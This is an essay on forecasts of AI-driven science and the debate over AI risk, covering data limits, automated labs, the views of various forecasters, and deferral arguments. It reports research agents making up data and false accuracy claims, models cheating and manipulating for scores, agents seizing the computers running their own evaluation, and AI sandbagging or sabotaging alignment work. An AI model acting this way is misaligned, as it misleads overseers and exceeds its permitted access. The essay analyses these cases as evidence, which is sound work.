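AI could skip more testing if it could learn a great deal from existing data. Yudkowsky takes an extreme position in "That Alien Message", a short story in which a world of very intelligent people works out the physics of another universe from a few pictures. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame.

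In principle, very little data could be enough to identify the right hypothesis. The answer to a well-chosen yes-or-no question can rule out half of the remaining hypotheses, so 30 answers could pick out one from a billion. A photograph contains millions of bits, each of which could in theory be such an answer.

titotal objects that most of those bits would be irrelevant to the question. Two apples dropped side by side fall at the same rate and don't visibly move towards each other, which looks like evidence that masses don't attract. In fact they do. But by Newton's law, two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would each move only about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds, and a gentle breeze would push them billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in the 18th century, but he needed heavy balls, a very sensitive balance and a case to keep out draughts.

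The video would also fit other theories. The apple might be falling because the camera is on an accelerating spaceship, for instance. Bayes' rule shows why more video wouldn't help to decide between two theories, A and B:

new odds of A over B = old odds × (probability of the data if A is true / probability of the data if B is true)

If both theories predict the same video, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. A superhuman mind could think of more theories and work out their predictions more accurately, but it would still need a measurement on which the predictions differ.

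Yudkowsky could reply that he only said the AI would consider general relativity, perhaps without thinking it the most likely theory. titotal's argument is weaker against this claim, but the ability it describes would also be much less useful for drug development, where the hard part is often finding out which of many plausible candidates works. titotal also concedes that a real AI would have far more information than a few frames of video.

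Yudkowsky and Soares take a milder position on their book's website, where they say the need for data will slow AI down, but less than people expect. They point out that Einstein's theory explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit before anyone tested it on new observations. This is a good example of old data containing an answer that nobody had noticed. But the data existed only because astronomers had spent a long time measuring Mercury's position very precisely.

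AI may also come to learn more from each example. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that AI could invent a learning method that needs no more examples than a person does, and that companies could then collect the data for most jobs in a few months. Such a method could help AI acquire practical laboratory skills, which people also learn from limited experience, but it wouldn't reveal what a new drug does to the liver after five years.

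### What has happened in laboratories?

In a closed-loop laboratory, AI uses the result of each experiment to choose the next one. *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) describes AI agents that design aptamers, short strands of DNA that stick to a chosen molecule. The usual method starts with at least ten trillion random strands and keeps those that stick, whereas the agents designed only about 1,000 strands per round. When their designs also began sticking to the wrong molecules, the agents found the cause in the raw data and switched to different structures.

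This kind of improved choice made the biggest difference in the drug example. But it doesn't make the work billions of times faster, because the usual method tests all the random strands together. DNA is also cheap to make and read, so aptamers are a much easier case than most drugs.

*Autonomous Research Agents*, an August 2026 survey, found only nine AI systems that carry out the full research cycle. Seven of them rely on automatic checks, such as running a program. Outsiders had confirmed the results of only one by physical experiment: CAMEO, a 2020 system for improving materials, which predates today's language models. Other systems do substantial parts of the work. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* reports that Robin, built by the nonprofit FutureHouse, found a possible drug for a condition that causes vision loss, proposed experiments to test it and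 analysed the data. Three US national laboratories have also built fully automated laboratories for materials research.

AI systems can also invent results. Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University and his colleagues gave two of them a deliberately noisy dataset that made perfect accuracy impossible. Undark reports that a newer version of Sakana's AI Scientist sometimes claimed 100% accuracy anyway. Both systems seem to have made up data at times while reporting that they had used the original. Newer systems may be more reliable, but the problem is especially serious in experimental science because a laboratory could spend months following up a false result.

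Jayatunga and colleagues counted completed trials, up to 2023, of drugs that AI helped to discover. They found that 21 of 24 drugs had passed phase I, which mainly tests safety, a rate well above the usual one. In phase II, which tests whether a drug seems to work, 4 of 10 had passed, which is about average for the industry. With so few drugs, the true phase II rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. These early results suggest that AI was helping companies to design safer molecules, but they don't show that it was choosing better ways to treat a disease. The results also predate today's much stronger models.

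Evidence about science as a whole is even thinner. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) reports that AI-related publications in the natural sciences rose by more than a quarter in 2025, to about 80,000. This shows that scientists are using and studying AI more, but not that they are discovering more. Forecasters shouldn't rely on a well-known 2024 paper by an MIT doctoral student, which reported that AI had greatly increased the number of new materials discovered at a large company. MIT disowned the paper in 2025, saying it had no confidence in the data.

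### A golden age, or ideas that keep getting harder to find?

The economist Noah Smith thinks AI is about to start a golden age of science. In Noahpinion, he argues that a shortage of talented people has been holding science back, and that AI removes this limit because companies can add researchers by adding chips. He also argues that AI can read the entire literature and apply ideas from one field to another.

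In one of Smith's examples, OpenAI divided a large dataset on the mouse brain among thousands of agents. The data showed how disrupting particular genes affects different types of cell. OpenAI's team estimated that the same analysis would have taken people months to a year. The agents found new leads on brain disease, which supports the claim that existing data contain undiscovered answers, but researchers still have to test those leads in the laboratory.

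Smith also expects AI to almost eliminate the time scientists spend waiting for theory. His own examples suggest this would often save little time. James Watson and Francis Crick, for example, needed only about a year to work out the structure of DNA once they had the right data.

The best-known evidence against a lasting golden age is "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. They found that keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the US economy, research productivity has halved about every 13 years.

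Smith replies that part of the decline comes from a fall in researchers' average ability. He cites Ekerdt and Wu, who estimate that the expansion of research has lowered the average ability of American researchers by 37–53%, because the most able people were already doing research. AI wouldn't have this problem, since every copy of a model is equally able. But a fall in ability of that size would reduce output per researcher only by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. Even if it applied fully to chip research, most of the eighteenfold decline would remain.

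If ideas get harder to find as people use up the easier ones, faster progress will use up the easier ones sooner. At ten times the normal pace, research productivity would halve about every 16 months instead of every 13 years, so the amount of research would have to double as often to sustain that pace. AI companies might manage this for a while with digital researchers, because computing power has been tripling every year, but laboratories and trials are very unlikely to grow that fast. A tenfold speed-up in biology would therefore last only if scientists learned much more from each experiment. So far, the clearest sign of that comes from aptamers, which are unusually cheap to test.

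## How do pessimists and optimists about AI risk judge these forecasts?

Expecting superhuman AI soon and fearing it are separate matters. Some people who expect it within a few years welcome it, and some of those who fear it most won't name a date. The chance of a catastrophe by a given date is roughly the product of two other chances:

chance that the AI arrives by then × chance of a catastrophe if it does

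Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if companies don't slow down, according to thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). In a lecture printed in Christiano and Wiblin's *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he says that building AI as fast as possible would carry a roughly 50% chance of an AI takeover. Multiplying the two gives about 17%, which fits his view that full-speed development would carry a risk well above 10% over the next year.

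Someone who accepts the 50% chance that superintelligence would lead to a takeover, but gives superintelligence itself a 3% chance, gets an overall risk of 1.5%. Someone who accepts the one-in-three chance of superintelligence, but thinks a takeover would follow only 4.5% of the time, gets the same figure. METR's report on Anthropic should worry the first person far more than the second, since the first person's estimate is low only because they think superintelligence is unlikely.

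| | Sees a serious risk of catastrophe | Thinks catastrophe unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Expects the capability soon | Kokotajlo, Christiano, Cotra | Kurzweil |
| Doubts it, or won't rest the case on a date | Yudkowsky, Soares | Narayanan, Kapoor, LeCun, Sacks |

### Alarmed, and expecting it soon

Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in November that he was "scared, sad, and angry". METR researcher Ajeya Cotra said that some of the evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year", according to Mother Jones. Christiano said a disaster might kill very large numbers of people within six months.

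All three count METR's report as important evidence about timing. Christiano was also impressed by how well AI now does research in mathematics and computer science. He draws on different evidence about danger, arguing that training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When companies penalize cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

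Christiano's main example is an incident in July, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took control of the computers running their own evaluation. He thinks this went almost the way a takeover attempt would. He says it differed mainly in that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. A sceptic could accept every measurement of AI's speed and still doubt that agents will come to see humans as obstacles or seek a complete takeover.

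Christiano acknowledges that he has no quantitative model or set of similar past events to support his numbers, and says any figure is "an expression of someone's subjective opinion". He also says the risk depends on what people do, so better security and slower development would lower his estimate. Cotra wants "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence". METR's report was the biggest single reason Lifland and colleagues moved their dates, so a finding that it overstated AI's contribution should move those dates back.

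Their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate opinions would be. Mother Jones points out that the people who work on these risks belong to a small community, and that Cotra and Christiano are married to each other. Even in that community, most people think the extreme risks are more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

### Alarmed, without a date

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that the end point is easier to predict than the timing. They compare this to predicting that an ice cube will melt in hot water without knowing where each molecule will go. They think superhuman AI built with anything like today's methods would pursue goals nobody chose, and that humanity would lose the resulting conflict.

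A missed date therefore doesn't count against them, but evidence that companies can reliably choose the goals of the systems they train would. This makes their position easier to defend than a forecast of 2027, but also harder to test, because nothing that happens before superhuman AI exists can show that people would survive its arrival.

Yudkowsky still pays close attention to capabilities. Zvi quotes him comparing the Riemann proof to a private company announcing "a million tons of 15% enriched uranium", which isn't weapons-grade but shows that the process works. He expects the same methods to improve AI at anything people can definitely test, including building better AI. He also thinks the proof answers an earlier doubt that AI might be solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it.

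Other pessimists doubt the near-term dates but still fear AI. In *AI #194*, thezvi tells readers to prepare for a crazy 2027 but also for reaching 2029 "while things look mostly normal".

### Expecting it soon, and welcoming it

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, is the clearest example of someone who expects human-level AI soon and looks forward to it. Since 1999 he has predicted that it will arrive in 2029, and he expects people to merge with the technology. He bases the date mainly on the long exponential growth of computing. Because he has kept it for more than 25 years, through both slow and fast progress, it's hard to say what would change his mind.

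A person can expect wonderful science from AI without believing that people will stay in control of it. Levent Alpöge was writing about scientific progress when he welcomed his own result as "one dawn across science of something far greater".

Several of the people most enthusiastic about the new capabilities are also afraid of them. Elon Musk welcomed the world to the "Singularity" after the Riemann proof, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), but he has warned about AI for more than a decade. Alexandr Wang, whose job as Meta's chief AI officer is to build superintelligence, thinks the proof shows that models will soon be intelligent enough to automate all of AI research. In Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*, he also finds it hard to imagine humanity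 keeping control of something 1,000 times smarter.

Noah Smith, who expects a golden age of science, writes in Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today* that AI may never be much better than the most thoughtful people at judgement and intuition. But he bets that today's AI could defeat humanity if it had permanent autonomy and long-term memory, highly capable robots, and a fully automated supply chain for making more AI. He suggests restricting at least one of these. If Smith is right, AI could be dangerous without ever matching the best scientists' research taste, so a forecast of superhuman research would be a poor guide to when the danger starts.

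### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published in April 2025, the same month as *AI 2027*. "Normal" is a less dismissive word than it sounds, since they put electricity and the internet in the same category. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains that they expect AI to transform the economy over decades, in four steps:

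1. Researchers invent a method, such as a new way to train models.
2. Companies turn it into products.
3. People and firms choose to use the products.
4. Organisations, laws and habits change to make good use of them.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect most valuable uses of AI to develop slowly, because each step depends on the ones before it and the early steps also need lessons from the later ones. Their example is Waymo's self-driving cars, which took many years because the company had to test each stage on real roads. AlphaZero, a chess program, became better than any human in only a few hours because it could learn by playing against itself, but they expect few valuable uses to be like that. They also give little weight to exam scores. GPT-4 reportedly beat about 90% of people on the bar exam, but they think this showed very little about whether it could practise law.

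These optimists think AI is unlikely to escape human control, partly because they expect people to have time to respond. The slow path they describe is partly a recommendation, because it depends on policies they want governments to adopt.

Their argument is strong for medicine and most of the economy but weaker for AI research, where the company that invents a tool can also be the first to use it. Anthropic's researchers can try a new model on their own work the day it finishes training, without waiting for laws or other firms to change. If METR is right, this shorter delay between invention and use is already speeding up progress.

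The two camps have since found some agreement. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which the AI Futures Project published in November 2025, both teams accepted that a strong form of AGI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it in the near future. The arrival of such a system would therefore give Narayanan and Kapoor a clear reason to change their minds. High benchmark scores wouldn't be enough, because both teams already expected most existing benchmarks to saturate soon.

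Hanania says in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* that people who see AI as a normal technology prefer market indicators, while the other camp listens to people in the industry. But some market indicators have favoured the faster forecasts. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* was too cautious, forecasting revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But most forecasters correctly predicted that GDP and employment would show no large effect yet.

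### LeCun and the White House

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, doubts both the forecasts and the danger. Two days after Alpöge's announcement, he pointed out that AI still can't drive a car everywhere a person can, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. He called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence". People replied that a 17-year-old has 17 years of experience of the world, and that robotaxis already carry passengers.

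LeCun's reason is technical. Language models predict the next word or part of a word from a limited vocabulary, but a video can continue in a practically infinite number of ways. In The Decoder's *The case against predicting tokens to build AGI*, he says a large model trains on text that would take a person half a million years to read. A four-year-old has seen a similar amount of data but understands basic physics far better. LeCun thinks AI needs a new design that learns abstract descriptions of the world.

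LeCun may well be right about robots, but an AI that replaces AI researchers wouldn't have to drive or pick anything up. The Riemann proof shows that systems built on language models can do some of the hardest intellectual work without a child's grasp of physics. His examples are better evidence against AI that can do everything than against the AI Futures Project's date for a superhuman AI researcher.

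In October 2024, he called fears of AI soon becoming dangerously powerful "complete B.S." in Mint's *This AI pioneer thinks today's AI is dumber than a cat*. This confidence comes partly from his low opinion of current systems, so his two beliefs aren't fully independent. If AI automated its own research in 2027, he would lose one reason for feeling safe but keep another, his belief that engineers can build systems that stick to objectives people give them.

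David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, also dismissed the forecasts, writing in August 2025 that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He argued that in a rapid take-off one model would improve itself and leave the others behind, whereas the leading companies' models were about equally good. This was a fair observation about 2025, but *AI 2027* had placed its take-off in 2027.

The Indian Express reports that Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, have more recently opposed calls to slow AI down. Someone could take this policy position because they doubt the forecasts, or because they believe them and want their country to build superhuman AI first.

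### Marcus and Amodei

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, is one of the harshest critics of short timelines. The Independent quotes him calling the narrative of *AI 2027* "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". Yet in 2023 he signed an open letter asking companies to pause training their most powerful models for six months, and he has long supported strict regulation. Much of his concern is that unreliable AI in the hands of irresponsible companies could do serious harm without being superhuman. He treats the models' errors as the most important evidence and gives much less weight to benchmark trends.

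That approach led Marcus to a poor judgment about mathematics. In July 2025, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt forecast rapid progress in the field, which Marcus called "pure fantasy". Within about 15 months, AI had solved hundreds of open problems.

Dario Amodei is hard to place for the opposite reason. He expects powerful AI soon and has written at length about the diseases it could cure, but in 2025 he also put the chance of things going really badly at 25%. In September 2026 he urged companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". ETV Bharat notes that he made this call during METR's investigation, which found that Anthropic was speeding up. His position is consistent if he thinks AI will probably go well but the remaining risk is unacceptable. Critics can still fairly ask why Anthropic accelerated while it waited for other companies.

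### Twenty-two people try to change each other's minds

If people disagreed about AI risk mainly because they forecast different capabilities, those who agreed about AI's abilities should largely agree about its dangers. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It recruited 11 specialists who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. For eight weeks in 2023, the two groups debated and looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds.

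| Median forecast | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, before the debate | 25% | 0.1% |
| The same, after the debate | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

Hardly anyone changed their estimate much, even though both groups thought very capable AI would probably arrive this century. Dividing each group's final risk estimate by the probability it gave to such AI arriving gives the risk if it does arrive, which is about 23% for the concerned group and 0.13% for the sceptics. The calculation is rough because it combines medians, but rounding can't explain a 170-fold difference.

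The participants also looked for questions that would have an answer by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. METR's November report doesn't settle that question because it measured the speed of research at Anthropic.

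Beliefs about the more distant future explained more of the disagreement. The sceptics gave AI a 30% chance of eventually causing human extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, but they mostly expected any such harm to come after 2100. Much faster change might therefore matter more to them now than the near-term questions did in 2023. The study had only 22 participants, so it is better evidence of how these people disagreed than of how common each view is.

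### Who gains from each forecast?

Doubters often accuse AI companies of exaggerating to raise money. The charge was especially tempting in November, because Anthropic was about to sell shares when Alpöge announced his proof. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* describes an initial suspicion that the announcement might be publicity for the sale, then accepts that the result checked out. Anthropic's motive was a good reason to check the proof carefully, but it didn't affect whether the proof was correct. The same motive matters more for METR's estimate because outsiders can't check it.

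Todd's review of 18 months of forecasts found that company leaders were too optimistic, but only slightly. Advances they predicted within six months typically took six to 18 months. Nearly everyone else underestimated progress, and by a larger margin. For example, the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics. Todd himself gave a 7% chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027.

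Commercial hype also doesn't explain why some employees want their own companies to slow down. In The Free Press Journal's *'All Humans Will Be Permanently Unemployable'*, Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, forecasts broadly superhuman AI around the end of 2027 and says companies should slow research to a quarter of its current pace. Lin's proposal would delay the next product by years, even if such warnings may also advertise how powerful the product is.

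The other camps have financial interests too. Jonas Vollmer, who worked on *AI 2027*, is at an investment firm that invested early in Anthropic, as Astral Codex Ten discloses. LeCun has founded a company to develop the kind of AI he says will succeed where language models fail. Nvidia, whose chief executive opposes a slowdown, sells AI chips. Dismissing forecasts because of financial interests would rule out nearly all of them.

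Optimists also accuse safety researchers of raising alarm out of self-interest, since predicting a near deadline brings them attention and donations. The researchers' forecasting records don't fit this accusation well. Kokotajlo moved his dates later in 2025, which drew some ridicule, and moved them earlier again in 2026. Christiano says his most obvious forecasting mistake was underestimating the pace of progress. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research this year by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3, according to thezvi.

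A subtler bias is more plausible, because people who already believe that AI is dangerous are more likely to choose a career in AI safety and then spend their time with others who agree. That can distort a whole group's judgement even if every member is honest. Naam, who thinks the group's charts are badly misleading, still calls the people behind them honest and often strikingly accurate. Optimists may also have motives for playing down the risk. Sacks worked for an administration that opposed most AI regulation, and he declared the rapid take-off theory wrong two years before its best-known scenario was due.

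### Do the standards keep moving?

People who expect fast progress complain that sceptics change their definition of real research whenever AI succeeds at it. Terence Tao seems to have done this. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* reports that in October he didn't expect a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before 2050, and thought one would require a new kind of AI and a new kind of mathematics. After the proof appeared, he said, "we've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did".

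Tao's forecast was wrong by more than 20 years, but he didn't change his standard. He had already valued the problem for the new mathematics a proof would need, so asking what mathematicians had learned from this one was consistent. The charge of changing standards would be fair against someone who had called the proof itself the test of real research and then also demanded an explanation.

Believers can lower the standard for superintelligence. Smith notes that people stopped treating calculation and memory as signs of intelligence once computers were good at them. But he declares that superintelligence has arrived because AI far exceeds people at some kinds of thinking, while most forecasters use the word for AI that exceeds them at nearly all kinds. Nobody calls chimpanzees superintelligent, even though, as Smith mentions, they have better working memory than humans.

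Yudkowsky says people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the obvious warning sign of dangerous AI, but this claim also needs some care. The best-known example is in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, where an AI turns the solar system into a computer to prove the hypothesis. Understanding AI describes this as a thought experiment about giving a goal to an AI that was already enormously powerful. It wasn't a prediction that any AI able to prove the hypothesis would be nearly that powerful, and Alpöge and Claude proved it with much less power.

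### Who has to prove what?

thezvi expects that if 2027 passes quietly, people will call everyone who warned about it "discredited". How much credibility forecasters should lose depends on the probabilities they gave. Suppose one forecaster gives a superhuman AI researcher a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 and a sceptic gives it 5%. If it doesn't arrive, the sceptic gave the actual outcome a 95% chance and the other forecaster gave it 40%, so the evidence favours the sceptic by a factor of about 2.4. If it does arrive, the evidence favours the other forecaster by a factor of 12.

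If a year passes without the predicted event, someone who had trusted the forecaster and the sceptic equally should think the sceptic about 70% likely to have the better model. That would damage the forecaster's credibility but fall far short of refuting the forecast. The damage would be smaller for someone like thezvi, who puts the chance of the event a little under 50%.

The two sides also disagree about who should bear the burden of proof, and each favors a rule that lets it win by default when the evidence is poor. Optimists say that people predicting something unprecedented should prove it before governments restrict a useful technology. Pessimists reply that companies building something potentially uncontrollable should first prove that it's safe.

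Deciding on precautions requires neither rule. A 10% chance of losing control of AI would justify considerable expense, just as people insure houses that probably won't burn down. But a precaution that makes sense only if the crisis comes in 2027 isn't worth the expense at those odds. thezvi accepts both points, and rejects plans that fail if superintelligence arrives in 2027 and plans that fail if it doesn't.

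## When is "a future AI will solve it" a good answer to an objection?

People often use forecasts of superhuman science to answer objections to something else. If a critic says that a plan will cause a serious problem, a supporter may reply that AI will solve the problem before it does much harm. This is a deferral argument, and in its simplest form it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. AI will be superhuman at science by some date.
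2. The problem is a scientific one.
3. So AI will solve the problem.

The first premise is a forecast and needs evidence of its own. Newport, in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, complains that some AI safety circles treat superintelligence as an article of faith. But even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. Doctors know far more medicine than their patients, yet they can't cure every disease. The argument needs five more premises:

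- The problem has a solution.
- AI finds the solution in time.
- The AI works on the problem as people asked.
- People can check the answer.
- Somebody has the means and the will to apply it.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a more careful version of this answer. On this view, a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals will take over and no other problem will matter, while one with the right goals can solve the other problems for us, so people would only need to work on its goals now. The paper accepts this reasoning for some problems but rejects it for many others.

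### What the argument leaves out

Some problems may have no practical solution, however intelligent the solver. The investment firm Pebblebed points to problems that computer scientists have strong reasons to think no machine can solve efficiently. Suppose the fastest way to solve a puzzle with n parts takes 2ⁿ steps. A computer a million times faster could handle only about 20 more parts in the same time, because 2²⁰ is about a million. This limit matters less when an approximate answer is good enough, as it often is. Other problems need experiments as well as thought. The Technium's *The Thinkism Fallacy* uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that greater intelligence alone can solve them.

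A solution can also come too late. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of people who use moderately capable AI to seize power. They would then control any superintelligence that came later, so nobody else could use it to remove them. Some agreements are also possible only while nobody knows which country will win. Today the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it, but a country that had already won would have no reason to share. New treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not make this much faster.

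The AI may not do what people asked. Carlsmith warns in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that an AI secretly seeking power could sabotage its research or deliberately do worse work than it could. An AI with no such plan could still produce answers that look right but are wrong, like the research systems that made up data.

How easily people could catch this depends on the kind of work. Carlsmith thinks research that tries to raise a number, such as a test score, is the easiest to judge. Ordinary science and mathematics are harder, but they have well-established methods for judging results. In philosophy and futurism, people mostly have to judge an answer by thinking about it, and they have a poor record of reaching agreement. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) adds that human judgement is systematically flawed on some tasks. Having more people check such work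 may not help much, because they may all make the same mistake. The paper's examples include deciding which research directions deserve resources, so the problem affects research taste too.

Finally, a correct answer from an AI helps only if people use it. Privacy rules or slow purchasing procedures could keep officials from using the best AI, and some officials may not trust it. Politicians can already get advice from impartial experts, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that they often choose advisers for their loyalty or ideology.

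### Circular, equivocal and unfalsifiable versions

A deferral argument is circular if people have to solve the problem before they can build the AI that is supposed to solve it. Suppose a company wants to train an AI that will invent a cheap source of power, but can't afford to train it without cheap power. Karpf's *On the Miraculous Tradition in Silicon Valley Thought* mocks investors for a similar mistake, expecting an invention because they need it: "We'll need a breakthrough in cold fusion, so we will have one."

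The argument is also circular if people can't trust the AI until they have solved the problem. For example, if they can't tell whether an AI is honest, asking it to design a test of honesty helps little unless they can check the test some other way.

But using AI to improve AI isn't always circular. In *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, compares it to engineers using computer chips to make better chips. This works because each generation of chips depends only on earlier ones. Carlsmith proposes something similar for safety research. AI would start with work that people can check by experiment or formal proof, and the results would help them judge the rest. A plan like this avoids circularity as long as its first step relies only on AI that people can already build and check.

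Other deferral arguments change the meaning of a word partway through. A speaker may use "superhuman" to mean better than people in one field when giving the evidence, and better than people in every field when drawing the conclusion. Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* gives the chess program Stockfish a rating of 3545, compared with 2839 for Magnus Carlsen, the top human player. By the standard rating formula, Stockfish would take about 98% of the points in a match, but it can only play chess. Bostrom writes that people might have expected great chess to require abstract concepts and flexible planning, but a special-purpose program turned out to be enough.

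Claude is a much more general system than Stockfish, so its success in mathematics is better evidence about other fields. MIRI also argues that some abilities are far more general than others. Humans, unlike mice, can build submarines and particle accelerators, using abilities that evolved for very different purposes. This shows that general problem-solving ability exists, but not how much any particular AI's success depends on it. Even MIRI, in *The Problem*, expects weaker AI systems to have a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills. Anyone who answers an objection with "a future AI will solve it" therefore has to name the field and either show that AI is good at it or explain why its skill in another field should carry over.

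The argument becomes unfalsifiable if its defender answers every objection by assuming a smarter AI, because the defender never says what the AI can't do. For example, a critic says that drug trials take years, and the defender replies that AI will simulate the patients. The critic then says that nobody has the data for such a simulation, and the defender replies that a smarter AI would need less data.

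The philosopher Karl Popper criticized a similar argument in *The New Promissory Materialism*. Some materialists accepted that they couldn't yet defend their view of the mind, but promised that brain research would eventually make talk of thoughts and feelings as outdated as talk of witches. Popper called this a baseless prophecy, because they hadn't tried to support it with a survey of recent brain research. He wrote that the materialist could offer only "a cheque drawn against his future prospects". He also considered the reply that science has often overturned what people thought they observed. He agreed that all knowledge is fallible, but pointed out that this would be just as good a reason to doubt that cats exist.

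Lane replies in *Promissory Metaphysics* that science has produced astounding results and that it is too early to give up on it when the tools for studying the mind are so new. Lane is right that a good record can justify some trust in future results, but the record has to be in work similar to what is being predicted. AI's record in mathematics is a good reason to expect more proofs, but a much weaker one to expect cures for diseases.

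Pessimists about AI make the same mistake when they answer every proposed safeguard by imagining an AI clever enough to defeat it, because they too are assuming an AI without stated limits. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's book isn't filled with evidence for its main claim.

### When waiting makes sense

Leaving a problem to future AI is reasonable when AI has already solved similar problems, people can easily check its answers, and delay does little harm. A conjecture in number theory that nobody urgently needs to settle may well meet all three conditions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives drug discovery as another example. If AI is about to make the search for candidate drugs much faster, extra searching by hand will matter only until that AI arrives.

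Even when progress is certain, waiting doesn't always get a job done sooner. In 1999 Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, worked out when astronomers should put off a long calculation until they could buy a faster computer. They assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. If a calculation takes N months on today's computer, and the astronomers wait s months before buying a new one, then:

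total time = s + N × 2^(−s/18)

Waiting shortens the total time only for calculations that would take more than 18 / ln 2 (about 26) months if started now. Astronomers with a 41-month calculation would finish about three months sooner by waiting a year. With a 24-month calculation, they should start at once.

*You should delay engineering heavy research* applies similar reasoning to AI safety research. It suggests assuming that AI will halve the coding time a project needs every year. A project that needs 12 months of coding today would need only three in two years' time. Waiting would save nine months of work, but the result would arrive after 27 months instead of 12, so waiting is worthwhile only if nobody needs the result sooner. The post looks back at papers from 2024 and judges that about half were mistimed. It makes exceptions for finding security flaws that attackers could exploit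 and for work that other researchers are waiting for.

### How likely is the whole chain?

A deferral argument works only if every step does, so the chance of success can be much lower than the chance of any single step. Here is an example with made-up numbers:

| Step | Chance, given all the earlier steps | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| AI has the necessary ability by the date | 0.5 | 0.5 |
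| It can produce a solution in time | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| It does as people asked | 0.8 | 0.28 |
| People check the solution and adopt it | 0.6 | 0.17 |

Each step is at least as likely as not, yet the whole chain has only about a 17% chance.

Each number has to be conditional on the steps before it. The 0.7, for example, is the chance of a solution in time if AI has the necessary ability. If there would be no solution without this ability, the overall chance of a solution in time is 0.35. Putting 0.35 in the second row would double-count the risk that the ability never arrives, and the final answer would fall to about 8%.

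Whether a 17% chance of an AI solution justifies waiting depends on the consequences of delay. Suppose people could fix the problem themselves for $100 million today, or wait and fix it later if AI fails. If the AI's solution would be free and the problem does no harm in the meantime, waiting is cheaper on average only if the later fix costs less than about $120 million (100 / 0.83). With a 90% chance of an AI solution, the later fix could cost up to $1 billion. If people couldn't fix the problem later, waiting would save $100 million now but leave an 83% chance of suffering the full harm.

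### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky warns against this kind of multiplication, because anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. He calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates it with an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each, and therefore no more than about 2% overall.

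By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave him 75%. Trump's early success had shown that he was a stronger candidate than Silver thought, which also made him more likely to pass the later stages. Silver knew that each probability had to be conditional on Trump passing the earlier stages. But it's hard to imagine a surprising success and then change your other estimates as much as you would if it really happened.

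The same could happen in the AI example. An AI that finds a solution early might also be good at explaining it, which would make checking easier. The answer would be 25% instead of 17% if each of the last three numbers were 0.1 higher, and about 11% if each were 0.1 lower.

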